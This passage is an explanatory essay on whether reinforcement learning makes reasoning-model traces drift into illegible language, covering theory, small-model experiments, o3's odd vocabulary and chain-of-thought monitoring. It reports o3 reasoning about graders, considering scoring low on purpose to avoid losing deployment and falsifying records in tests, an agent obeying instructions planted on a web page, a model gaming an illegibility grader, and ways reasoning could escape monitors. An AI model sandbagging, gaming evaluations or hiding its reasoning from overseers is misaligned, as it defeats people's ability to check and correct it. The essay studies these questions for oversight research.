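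Their last theorem is the one behind the pessimistic conclusion. Write R(π) for a model's expected reward. For every finite cap ε on drift, there is a looser finite cap δ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{LD(\pi) \le \epsilon} R(\pi) \;<\; \max_{LD(\pi) \le \delta} R(\pi)$$

The proof starts from a model that always answers correctly. It gives wrong answers zero probability, but people sometimes give wrong answers, so its drift is infinite and exceeds any finite cap. Mixing a little of this model into the best model that a given cap allows produces a blend that earns more reward. The blend must exceed the cap, because no model within the cap can earn more than the best one.

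### Perfect answers count as infinite drift

That proof doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written. Even if the perfect model wrote exactly the reasoning people write, its drift would still be infinite because it never gets an answer wrong.

Suppose that people answer a problem correctly 60% of the time, whatever reasoning they wrote first. A model writes the same reasoning as people, with the same frequencies, but answers correctly with probability a. All of its drift then comes from the answers:

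$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{a} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{1-a}$$

The table gives the result in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, along with the divergence in the opposite direction.

| Model's accuracy | From people to model | From model to people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 99.99% | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.51 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.9 nats to the drift, even though the reasoning is unchanged. The divergence in the opposite direction never exceeds ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51 nats, however accurate the model becomes, so capping it at 0.52 would not reduce the reward. Measured on the reasoning alone, this model's drift would be zero.

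The result about unlimited drift depends much less on the direction in which divergence is measured. Suppose a model always writes the same hundred tokens, each of which a person would write one time in 50,000. The divergence from model to people is about 1,080 nats, and it would be higher for longer gibberish.

In reply to examples like the one in the table, Sullivan and Koller argue that if people who write certain reasoning tend to go on to a wrong answer, and the model goes on from the same words to the right one, the words must have changed their meaning. One of their own traces shows how this can happen. In the problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the model has to find how many they have together. A small Gemma model trained on correct answers wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", then added 20 to get the right answer, 120. Someone who believed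 that Lily had 100 friends would have added Amy's 70 and answered 170. In this trace, "Lily's total" seems to mean the number of friends the two girls would have without Amy's extra 20.

But a model can become more accurate in other ways. It may make fewer slips in the last step, such as copying down the wrong number after reasoning well. It may also work out the answer internally instead of using the trace, which makes the trace unfaithful but doesn't change what its words mean.

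More importantly, the model may write sound reasoning more often than people do. If people's right answers in the example all followed sound reasoning and their wrong answers all followed flawed reasoning, a model that wrote sound reasoning 99% of the time, in the same words people use, would still have a drift of 1.18 nats. Every word would keep its ordinary meaning, and the traces would be better on average than people's.

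This could work even when sound reasoning is very rare. If one person in a million would solve a problem, a model that always reasons as those few people do has a divergence from model to people of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, for the whole solution. That is far less than the 1,080 nats for a hundred tokens of gibberish. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out highly accurate models that reason in ordinary language. Whether training would produce them depends on how reinforcement learning searches.

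### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning seems to prefer solutions close to where it starts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by the fact that it trains on the model's own attempts. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 600 succeed, of which 599 are in English and one is in gibberish. A model that always answered like the successful attempts would be perfectly accurate and would still write gibberish only one time in 600. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always succeed, this filtered one has the smallest divergence from the original:

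$$\min_{\pi \text{ always correct}} D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln(\text{original success rate})$$

With a success rate of 60%, this is 0.51 nats, the same ceiling as in the table. They also prove that the usual kind of reinforcement learning converges to the closest model that always succeeds, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that blending any two possible models gives another possible model, which isn't true of neural networks with a fixed design.

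Their experiments support this. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's older abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted the damage well, explaining 96% of the variation in a toy experiment with images of digits and 71% in language models. In the toy experiment, they could also calculate the set of correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. Fine-tuning on those labels did even less damage than reinforcement learning, so the damage depended on the size of the divergence rather than on the choice of algorithm.

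Shenfeld and colleagues also compared algorithms that learn from failed attempts with ones that don't. Learning from failures made little difference, but models trained on their own fresh attempts stayed much closer to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the lower rate of forgetting to these fresh attempts rather than to a KL penalty.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions before and after reinforcement learning. The team had trained versions of the model solve competition problems, then compared the trained and original models' predictions at each token position in those solutions. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for a version trained with DAPO, an algorithm with no KL penalty, and at over 98% for another version trained under tighter constraints. Supervised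 fine-tuning changed far more positions. Where reinforcement learning did change the predictions, it mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the original model.

A sixth of the tokens in a long trace can still be a lot of strange text. The comparison also gives both models everything the trained model has written so far. If the trained model starts a phrase strangely, the original may well predict a strange continuation, and those positions will count as unchanged.

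If reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has, the original model should match the trained one given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this across several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more problems with many attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) got results on par with reinforcement learning by sampling more cleverly from the original model, without training it.

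These results suggest that rare correct reasoning often just becomes more common. They also show a loss of variety, which would count as drift under Sullivan and Koller's measure.

There are exceptions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for each correct step rather than only for the answer. It reached over 90% accuracy on a reasoning task and combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference ones. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found considerable forgetting when they trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in a row. They chose the tasks partly because the models gave the answers low probability. On a range of other benchmarks, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with one common reinforcement learning algorithm, to 50.9% with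 another, and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues measured lost abilities rather than strange language, but their results suggest that reinforcement learning moves models further from their starting point when the tasks are unfamiliar.

### The novel-task hypothesis

Sullivan and Koller accept RL's Razor and build on it. If the original model can already solve a task some of the time, training can succeed by making those solutions more frequent, and the language should hardly change. They call this *behaviour sharpening*. If the model can't solve the task, training has to find new behaviour, and the language may drift as a side effect because the reward doesn't favour ordinary language.

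This might happen because a single successful trace, including its odd phrases, has an outsized influence when only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. When most attempts succeed, hundreds of ordinary traces outweigh an odd one.

To test the hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The models had only been pretrained. School arithmetic is hard for models this weak, so it could stand in for the tasks that challenge larger models, and GSM8K includes human solutions to imitate. Sullivan and Koller trained each model five times by reinforcement learning and five times by supervised fine-tuning, with different random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

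Sullivan and Koller measured legibility by how well other models could follow the reasoning, using a test similar to one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed the partial traces to three small models trained to follow instructions. Without seeing the problem, these models had to guess which answer the trace was heading for. A guess counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong. Sullivan and Koller hoped that averaging across three different models would approximate human language, since the three are unlikely to have drifted from it in the same direction.

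In the table, a negative legibility difference means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. The differences are areas under a curve across the ten cuts, so their signs and relative sizes are easier to interpret than the numbers themselves.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
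| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Llama and Gemma drifted and Qwen didn't, as the hypothesis predicts. Only Qwen could already do much of the arithmetic. Before training, all three models answered the problem, then invented another and answered that too, and the grader took the last answer. Qwen scored only 20% this way, but its first answer was correct in another 41% of cases. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. If a correct first or last answer counts, Qwen started at 61%, Llama at 8% and Gemma at 3%, so Llama and Gemma had much more to discover.

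Sullivan and Koller also had each trained model read traces from the other four runs of the same kind. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement learning runs understood one another less well than the fine-tuning runs did (differences of −0.17 and −0.09), and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. Some of this gap is expected, because the fine-tuned models had all imitated the same solutions. The differences were smaller than with the outside readers, so the runs may have shared some of their new habits, though the two sets of readers aren't equally skilled. For Qwen, the reinforcement learning runs understood one another much better than the fine-tuning runs did (a difference of 0.56).

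The models' answers depended on the traces. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a trace with one of similar length from a different problem, the models became far less likely to give their original answers.

### How much the experiment shows

The runs almost certainly had no KL penalty, since Sullivan and Koller used DAPO and list no penalty weight among their settings. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the algorithm, drops the penalty as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to write long reasoning. The experiment therefore measured drift without this restriction and doesn't show how much would remain with it.

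With only three models, other explanations for the pattern are possible. Qwen differs from the others in size and pretraining as well as arithmetic skill. Gemma should have had the most to discover, yet it drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller explain that a model that almost never succeeds gets too little signal from the reward to change much. That is plausible, but it means a small amount of drift can fit the hypothesis whether a task is too easy or too hard. A better test would vary task difficulty for a single model.

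On the reading test, wordiness may also look like drift. On a problem about sheep in three cities, the fine-tuned Llama worked out the total in three short sentences. The version trained by reinforcement learning took five, with openings like "The number of sheep in Charleston is 4 times as many as Seattle's". If a trace uses more words to restate the problem, a reader who sees 60% of it has seen less of the calculation, even if every sentence is clear. But the five-sentence trace also gives 240 as the total for all three cities before adding the 20 sheep in Seattle, so a reader who stopped there would guess wrong because the trace misstated the total.

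For Llama and Gemma, the more legible method was also more accurate, so accuracy didn't require unreadable reasoning on this task. But fine-tuning had the advantage of human solutions, which Sullivan and Koller point out are hardest to get for the new problems on which developers train their most capable models.

The paper acknowledges that its experiments used only very small models and a single dataset, and that the drift was much milder than in some traces from leading models. It also doesn't test its theorem about caps and reward experimentally. One useful test would be to limit drift in the reasoning alone and measure whether accuracy falls on tasks that are new to the model.

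Research on language mixing offers some further support for a link with difficulty. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder problems across models and languages, and *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced mixing of English and Chinese mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), models that reasoned in other languages shifted towards their main pretraining language as their performance improved, and the shift was stronger on harder tasks. But hard tasks aren't necessarily new to the model. A shift towards the model's strongest language also fits RL's Razor, if its attempts in that language already tend to succeed.

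Training on hard problems may also make reasoning traces wordier. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on a hard problem strengthened internal features linked to long connecting phrases more than those linked to solving the problem. This pattern resembles Llama's padded arithmetic more than the broken fragments in o3's reasoning.

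Rewarding only the answer can even make reasoning easier to monitor for a while. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found this early in training, though only with some training data, and the diversity of the data was important. Developers can also change what the reward depends on. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a weaker model with fixed weights sometimes took over partway through the reasoning, so the stronger model's reward depended partly on what the weaker one wrote next. The stronger model's word choice then stayed closer to the weaker model's than under ordinary reinforcement learning.

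## Do the strange words in reasoning help the model, or are they accidents of training?

A reward that ignores the reasoning allows strange words, but it doesn't explain why a model would start writing them. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) lists six possible explanations. Several could be true at once, and a word might start as an accident and become useful later.

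| Explanation | Why the strange text appears | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | The new words help the model think better or in fewer tokens | Deleting them hurts accuracy a lot, and their frequencies follow the same curve as words in human languages |
| Spandrels | Training reinforces meaningless words along with good reasoning | Deleting them costs little or nothing |
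| Clearing the context | Filler gets the model out of a rut by pushing its old reasoning further back | The words come in long runs, and models with tools write fewer of them |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model is hiding its reasoning from people | The words are more common where someone is likely to be checking |
| Undirected drift | Nothing holds the language in place, so it wanders | Penalizing strange language costs no accuracy |
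| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | The words appear on unusual questions and don't become much more common during training |

Deleting the strange text is a weak test of whether it helps the model. When Jose deleted it, accuracy fell by about half, but the deletion also removed the readable reasoning that came later in each trace. Removing only the strange text would still leave the model with a text unlike what it normally writes, which might itself lower accuracy. The prediction about word frequencies is an even weaker test, because random typing also produces a few very common "words" and many rare ones.

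### How a useless habit earns a reward

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares them. An attempt with reward r<sub>i</sub> gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If four of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, μ and σ are both 0.5. Each success then scores +1 and each failure −1. Every token in a success gets the same push upwards, and every token in a failure gets the same push downwards, whatever it contributed.

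Suppose the model repeats the word "illusions" in about half of its attempts, and the repetition has no effect on the answer. In one group of attempts, the repetition happens to appear in three successes and one failure. Training then reinforces it three times and discourages it once, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the word.

This kind of luck averages out over many groups. With these numbers, net pushes of +2 and −2 each occur in about 11% of groups. After 100 groups, luck will typically leave the total 10 or 15 pushes above or below zero. A habit that appears in 56% of successes and 44% of failures gains about half a push per group, or roughly 50 pushes after 100 groups. Over a long training run, even a weak link with success therefore affects the total much more than luck does.

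This arithmetic assumes the habit's frequency is fixed, but in real training each update changes it. If a useless word becomes nearly universal by chance, few attempts without it are left for comparison, and the word can persist. In that case, the spandrel and drift explanations describe the same process.

For training to make a strange word more common, on average, attempts that include it must also do better than attempts that got equally far without it. 1a3orn imagines a model that stumbles and repeats a word just after some good reasoning, so that training reinforces the stumble along with the reasoning. But suppose four attempts reach the good reasoning, two then stumble while two carry on normally, and all four succeed. Training reinforces stumbling and carrying on normally equally, so the model becomes no more likely to stumble at that point.

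Meaningless tokens might help the model slightly by giving it more computation. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the model benefits to a limited extent from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of its own reasoning. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and the model seems to use some of these passes to work on the problem. Filler helps much less than ordinary reasoning because it can't carry an intermediate result from one step to the next.

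In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose suggested that the odd words in reasoning traces aren't part of the reasoning but may still help the model by triggering extra passes through the network. He expected a model to do worse without them, though not much worse, and Schoen strongly agreed.

A model can also keep writing reasoning that was once useful but no longer is, which some researchers call *vestigial reasoning*. In one experiment, a model learned by reinforcement learning to approve or deny loan applications according to a hidden rule. When the researchers then made it answer without writing any reasoning, most of its answers stayed the same. The reasoning may have helped early in training, but by the end the model could apply the rule without it, and the reward did not discourage the extra text.

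The same setup shows how irrelevant reasoning can earn a reward. When the hidden rule was to approve only applicants with negative net income, a model that mentioned income was likely to draw the sensible conclusion and get the answer wrong, so training reinforced reasoning about other things. If the reward had included a penalty for each token, most of this useless text would probably have disappeared.

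### Gibberish in a large training run

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its Code World Model, describes something close to the spandrel mechanism outside a toy experiment. Meta used reinforcement learning to train the model to solve mathematics problems, write programs and fix faults in software. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became less common early in this training. Later it could become more common again, because some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. Meta saw this especially in the software-fixing tasks, where an attempt could involve up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, so a single score gave very little information about any particular phrase.

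Meta used no KL penalty. Instead, its engineers threw out any attempt containing a token that was both rare in the vocabulary and very improbable where it appeared. The cutoff for the second condition was

$$\log P < -\log(128{,}256) - 2$$

where 128,256 is the size of the vocabulary. This works out at a probability below about one in 950,000, several times less likely than picking the token at random. The filter stopped the growth in gibberish. It wouldn't stop a familiar word from changing its meaning, because such a word is neither rare nor improbable.

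The early decline suggests that gibberish mostly hindered the models, which fits the spandrel explanation better than the efficient-language one. It also counts against the idea that models write filler to clear their context. 1a3orn expected models with tools to need less filler, since running a command also breaks up a repetitive line of thought, but Meta saw the most growth in tasks where the model ran commands and edited files.

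### Does shorthand save tokens?

If strange words made reasoning more efficient, a penalty for length should encourage them. DeepSeek V3.2 is a good model to test this on, because DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. 1a3orn gave it logic puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal.

The model's reasoning became terser as it went on. It started with mostly complete sentences, then dropped verbs such as "is" and left out the spaces after commas. It also gave the animals short names. But a short word isn't necessarily cheap for a language model, which pays by the token rather than by the letter:

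| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

One later passage with abbreviated words took 92 tokens as the model wrote it and 89 after 1a3orn spelled the words out. The abbreviations would save a person some typing, but they didn't save the model any tokens, so the model most likely picked them up from human notes.

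The model also sometimes switched to Chinese. Most of the Chinese made sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least"). One fragment, 也不知到, is a misspelling of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). Both 到 and 道 are pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily select the wrong one. The model presumably learned the mistake from text that people had typed this way.

1a3orn read hundreds of traces from openly available models and concluded that their shorthand consistently imitates human shorthand. The evidence for DeepSeek V3.2 is convincing about the abbreviations, but the comparison of 92 and 89 tokens covers only one passage. Leaving out "is" and "the" does save tokens, so the length penalty may well have encouraged the clipped grammar. An OpenAI model in *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* also leaves out small words, as in "So we need implement analyze polynomial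 completely? Many details. Hard." Both models could have learned this hurried style because it is already common in human text and is a little shorter.

This account doesn't explain o3's "disclaim disclaim" or "vantage illusions parted". People don't write notes like that, and repeating a word can't save tokens.

1a3orn also argues that inventing a language is rarely the best way to solve a problem. People invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they add it to a language they already have. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, hasn't played a part in any important scientific discovery. The comparison with people is weakened by the fact that human languages have to work for other people, while a model's reasoning has no other reader during outcome-based training. Training also changes what words mean to a model as a side effect of everything else it learns,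 so the model's language could change gradually without anyone deliberately inventing a new one.

Anthropic tested whether the exact wording of the reasoning matters. It replaced Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. Anthropic concludes that, at least in mathematics, the model doesn't use its reasoning text in ways people can't read. Paraphrasing would probably have destroyed a private code. The result is only weak evidence about o3, whose reasoning is much stranger.

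### Paying a model to be illegible

In another experiment, a researcher tried to produce useful gibberish. He or she trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 7,500 mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct answers and for reasoning that didn't look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored how illegible the reasoning was. The longest runs had 4,000 training steps, with about four million attempts and a billion tokens.

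With a simple grading prompt, the model learned to cheat. It wrote a long passage of nonsense, full of invented words like "endorance", then solved the problem in ordinary language. In another run, it wrote a normal solution and repeated the last line until it ran out of space, which raised its illegibility score a little.

The researcher then told the grader to find the lines that looked most like ordinary mathematical reasoning and judge only those, so hiding a normal solution inside nonsense no longer worked. The model now wrote text like "We using the we utilize these the the have the", which changed little from problem to problem. Its accuracy was far lower than with readable reasoning and only slightly higher than with no reasoning. The small advantage over no reasoning didn't grow during training, so the model didn't seem to be slowly developing a code.

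This is evidence against the idea that an efficient private language is easy to find. If it were easy, a model rewarded for finding one should have made some progress in four million attempts. But a small model may not be capable enough with language to develop a good code, and the researcher didn't try many training settings with the stronger grader.

The experiment is also compatible with the mild drift that Sullivan and Koller found in models of about the same size. It would have scored a sentence like "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100" as ordinary mathematics. A model can drift this way one word at a time, but it would have to replace nearly everything at once to reason in a code that doesn't look like mathematics at all.

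### Breakdowns, secrets and clashing habits

The idea that filler clears the context comes partly from an o3 trace about answering questions badly on purpose. The model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the task. 1a3orn suggests that this filler could help the model the way a walk or a video game helps a person stuck on a problem. If the model reasons better afterwards, training will reinforce the filler.

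The main difficulty with the idea that o3's loops help it solve problems is that they are much rarer in versions from before its safety training, though Schoen originally assumed they came from the reinforcement learning that taught it to solve problems. If loops had helped, they should have been common by the end of that reinforcement learning, because it rewarded the model for solving problems.

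OpenAI's safety training for its o-series models includes deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, this method fine-tunes the model on examples that contain reasoning about written safety rules as well as answers, so it trains the reasoning text directly. Schoen thinks this stage was largely responsible for the increase in loops. That would be surprising, because a model trained to imitate examples normally stays close to them. A model wrote the examples, so they might have contained some of o3's odd vocabulary, but the comparison between versions of o3 can't show whether this was the cause.

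Some people think o3 was hiding something, but the evidence in *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* doesn't show that it was trying to. The piece, by a critic of OpenAI, describes o3's reasoning as "clearly optimized for illegibility" to the "watchers" that o3 often mentions. Its evidence is that the text looks as if it had formed under hostile pressure, that OpenAI never explained the strange wording, and that later models write this way less.

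The word counts are evidence against the idea that o3 used "marinade" to avoid being understood. If it had, the word should have been more common in tests of its honesty than in science questions, but it was slightly less common. 1a3orn also sees no easy way for reinforcement learning to teach a model to hide its thoughts if the reward never depends on them. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 did adopt a "disguised vocabulary" on purpose, but only within a single task, and they said so in their reasoning.

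Conflicting habits could explain some odd passages, much as a distracted person might put the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. If so, practice should help, and strange language shouldn't increase much during training. Neither seems true of the best-documented cases. o3 used words like "scoreboard" more as training went on, and Claude Mythos 5 was still filling its card puzzles with incomprehensible text near the end of training, despite plenty of practice.

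Undirected drift is harder to rule out. 1a3orn compares it to the language of people isolated on an island for four centuries, which would change even if the changes weren't useful there. If drift alone explained the strange words, training a model to use ordinary language shouldn't make it worse at its tasks. But DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made it slightly worse, so mixing languages may help a little. This result doesn't show that "vantage" or "illusions" helps, because DeepSeek's reward measured only the share of words in the right language.

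### The watchers and the scoreboard

The strongest evidence that odd words can carry useful content comes from o3's *metagaming*, or reasoning about graders and monitors that aren't part of a task's scenario. During the stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied with OpenAI, metagaming became more common in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. This stage included no alignment tests, yet when o3 was given them, the share of traces in which it said it was facing one rose from 2% to 20.6%. On the engineering tasks, the share of traces in which o3 said this stayed at zero.

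The increase wasn't just a result of longer reasoning. In one test, which pushes the model to falsify records at a treatment plant, metagaming increased steadily while the traces stayed about the same length.

Another test had two versions. In one, o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment. In the other, scoring below the threshold would stop it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where o3 would be deployed only if it hid its ability. So at least this part of o3's reasoning responded to the situation and wasn't noise.

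Where "scoreboard" stands for a grader, deleting it would remove what the sentence is about. Such words are therefore unlikely to be spandrels, but they aren't necessarily efficient. "Grader" would have meant the same thing, and a reader would have understood it. Thinking about graders may have helped o3 get higher rewards while its choice of words was arbitrary.

It can be hard to tell what function a phrase serves, as in a trace that Schoen posted in the comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In the trace, o3 is deciding whether to give wrong answers on purpose. It reasons that a low score can't show whether a model is cunning or just incompetent. Then it writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" and argues that a typical model is capable, so one that scores low must be doing so deliberately.

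The phrase appears where a person might write "but there's a catch", and a reader can skip it and still follow the argument. It may be how o3 marks a turn in its reasoning, which might help the model change direction, or it may be a leftover from training that tends to appear at such moments. In the same trace, "But bigger vantage" introduces a broader view of the problem, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "vantage".

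Schoen warns against reading too much into such passages. He says o3's reasoning is so non-linear and so dependent on its own vocabulary that it can fit several incompatible explanations of why the model acted as it did.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. The share of o3's traces that contained it fell from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task and from 54.9% to 2.7% in the test about falsified records, where the model also mostly stopped cheating. In the test about scoring low on purpose, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether o3 stopped metagaming in the falsified-records test or only stopped writing it down.

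### Is drift what happens by default?

In 2026, Schoen argued with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn about whether outcome-based training normally leads to semantic drift. Schoen thinks it does unless developers prevent it, though he doesn't claim that models invent a complete new language. He thinks cheap ways to limit drift probably exist, but doubts that companies will be disciplined enough to use them well.

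His main evidence is o3, whose words changed meaning before any safety training. He also points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning DeepSeek itself found hard to read, and to the gibberish in Meta's training run. When a company's model has tidy, readable reasoning, he suspects that the company trained the reasoning to look that way, intentionally or not.

nostalgebraist sees o3 as the exception. In their experience, reasoning from the Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. Even the samples from o3 before its safety training, which don't have the loops, seem to them harder to read than anything from the other families. They conclude that there is little evidence about what makes reasoning legible, and that it probably depends on details of the training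 and on the model's style when it starts.

1a3orn emphasizes the style a model has before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a new model on reasoning written by an older one, so oddities can pass from one generation to the next. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces in this way. If so, the word "illusions" in GPT-5's reasoning isn't a second case of drift, and counting o3 and its successors separately would overstate the evidence.

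1a3orn had also suggested that the published examples of strange reasoning might be as highly selected as one in a thousand. After another participant pointed to the word frequencies, 1a3orn accepted that the odd words were very common in o3, but still thought the published passages were unusually strange.

nostalgebraist's sharpest objection is that no observation seems able to count against Schoen's view. If a model's reasoning is illegible, that supports the view. If it is legible, the developer may have intervened in secret. OpenAI's own intervention makes the second step less convincing, because training o3's reasoning directly seems to have made it harder to read. Schoen replied that fine-tuning on examples and rewarding reasoning for looking good are different kinds of pressure. He also argued that readable models with unknown training should count as no evidence either way.

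That reply is fair, but it leaves very few models as evidence. Outsiders know enough to learn from the training of R1-Zero, Meta's Code World Model and, in part, o3. R1-Zero mixed languages, o3 gave familiar words new uses, and the Code World Model produced gibberish that a simple filter could stop. These cases show that outcome-based training can disturb a model's language in several ways, but not that any one kind of drift is normal.

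Jose's study seemed to provide more cases until the second run of R1. In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose wrote that Schoen's claims still held up pretty well without the study.

### Reasoning that the graders could see

Schoen's suspicion about hidden pressure was partly right. Anthropic says it generally doesn't train Claude's reasoning to look any particular way. But its report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed how the models reason.

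*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes an earlier, separate error that affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders could also see the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that grader models had also seen the reasoning of some of its recent models during training.

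A grader that sees a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily base the reward on it. One commenter on the Anthropic incidents noted that a program checking whether an office task is finished doesn't need the model's reasoning. Another replied that a grader might well give a lower score to a model that stated a plan to cheat. Anthropic confirms that some of the graders were preference models, which score text by how good it seems, and the reasoning could have affected their scores.

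Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidents aren't the main reason Claude's traces look the way they do. He thinks training on the visible answer also affects the reasoning, because the model doesn't separate the two very strongly and sometimes reasons in the answer. He is mostly concerned that Claude writes down less of its thinking. A model could leave out some of its thinking and still write in ordinary English, so this pressure needn't make the vocabulary clearer.

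Anthropic also describes how Claude's style passes from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Both sides can use this history: nostalgebraist and 1a3orn can point out that readable reasoning came from a good starting style, and Schoen can point out that the style goes back to models with that incentive.

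An inherited style doesn't always prevent drift, as Claude Mythos 5's card puzzles show. Sullivan and Koller's small models had no reasoning style to inherit, and only the two that were weak at arithmetic drifted. To separate the effects of starting style, task difficulty and pressure on the reasoning, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, changing one of these factors at a time. The developer would also have to hide the traces from the graders, except when testing the effect of showing them.

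## What does unreadable reasoning mean for overseeing a model?

Developers read reasoning traces to find out what a model is about to do and why. There are far too many traces for people to read, so another language model, called a *monitor*, usually does most of the reading. It checks each trace, often along with the model's actions, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to investigate. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that monitoring can catch honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

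### Why a plan tends to appear in the text

A transformer needs its trace as working memory for long chains of steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore conclude that a model must put some of its reasoning into text on hard enough tasks, and they add that people can understand this text by default. They call this the *externalized reasoning property*. Sabotaging a project without getting caught probably takes a lot of planning, so part of the plan should appear in the trace.

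Experiments with hints support the first half of this. Dhoot, replicating a result by Emmons and colleagues, found that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones. When a hint was useful only after some calculation, the models had to write the calculation in their traces.

Models also write down intentions when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues quote one that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their habit of doing so. The habit is less secure, since a penalty on long reasoning might be enough to weaken it.

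The argument from need has gaps too. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a database, take so little planning that a model may not need to write any of it out. A model might also write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations.

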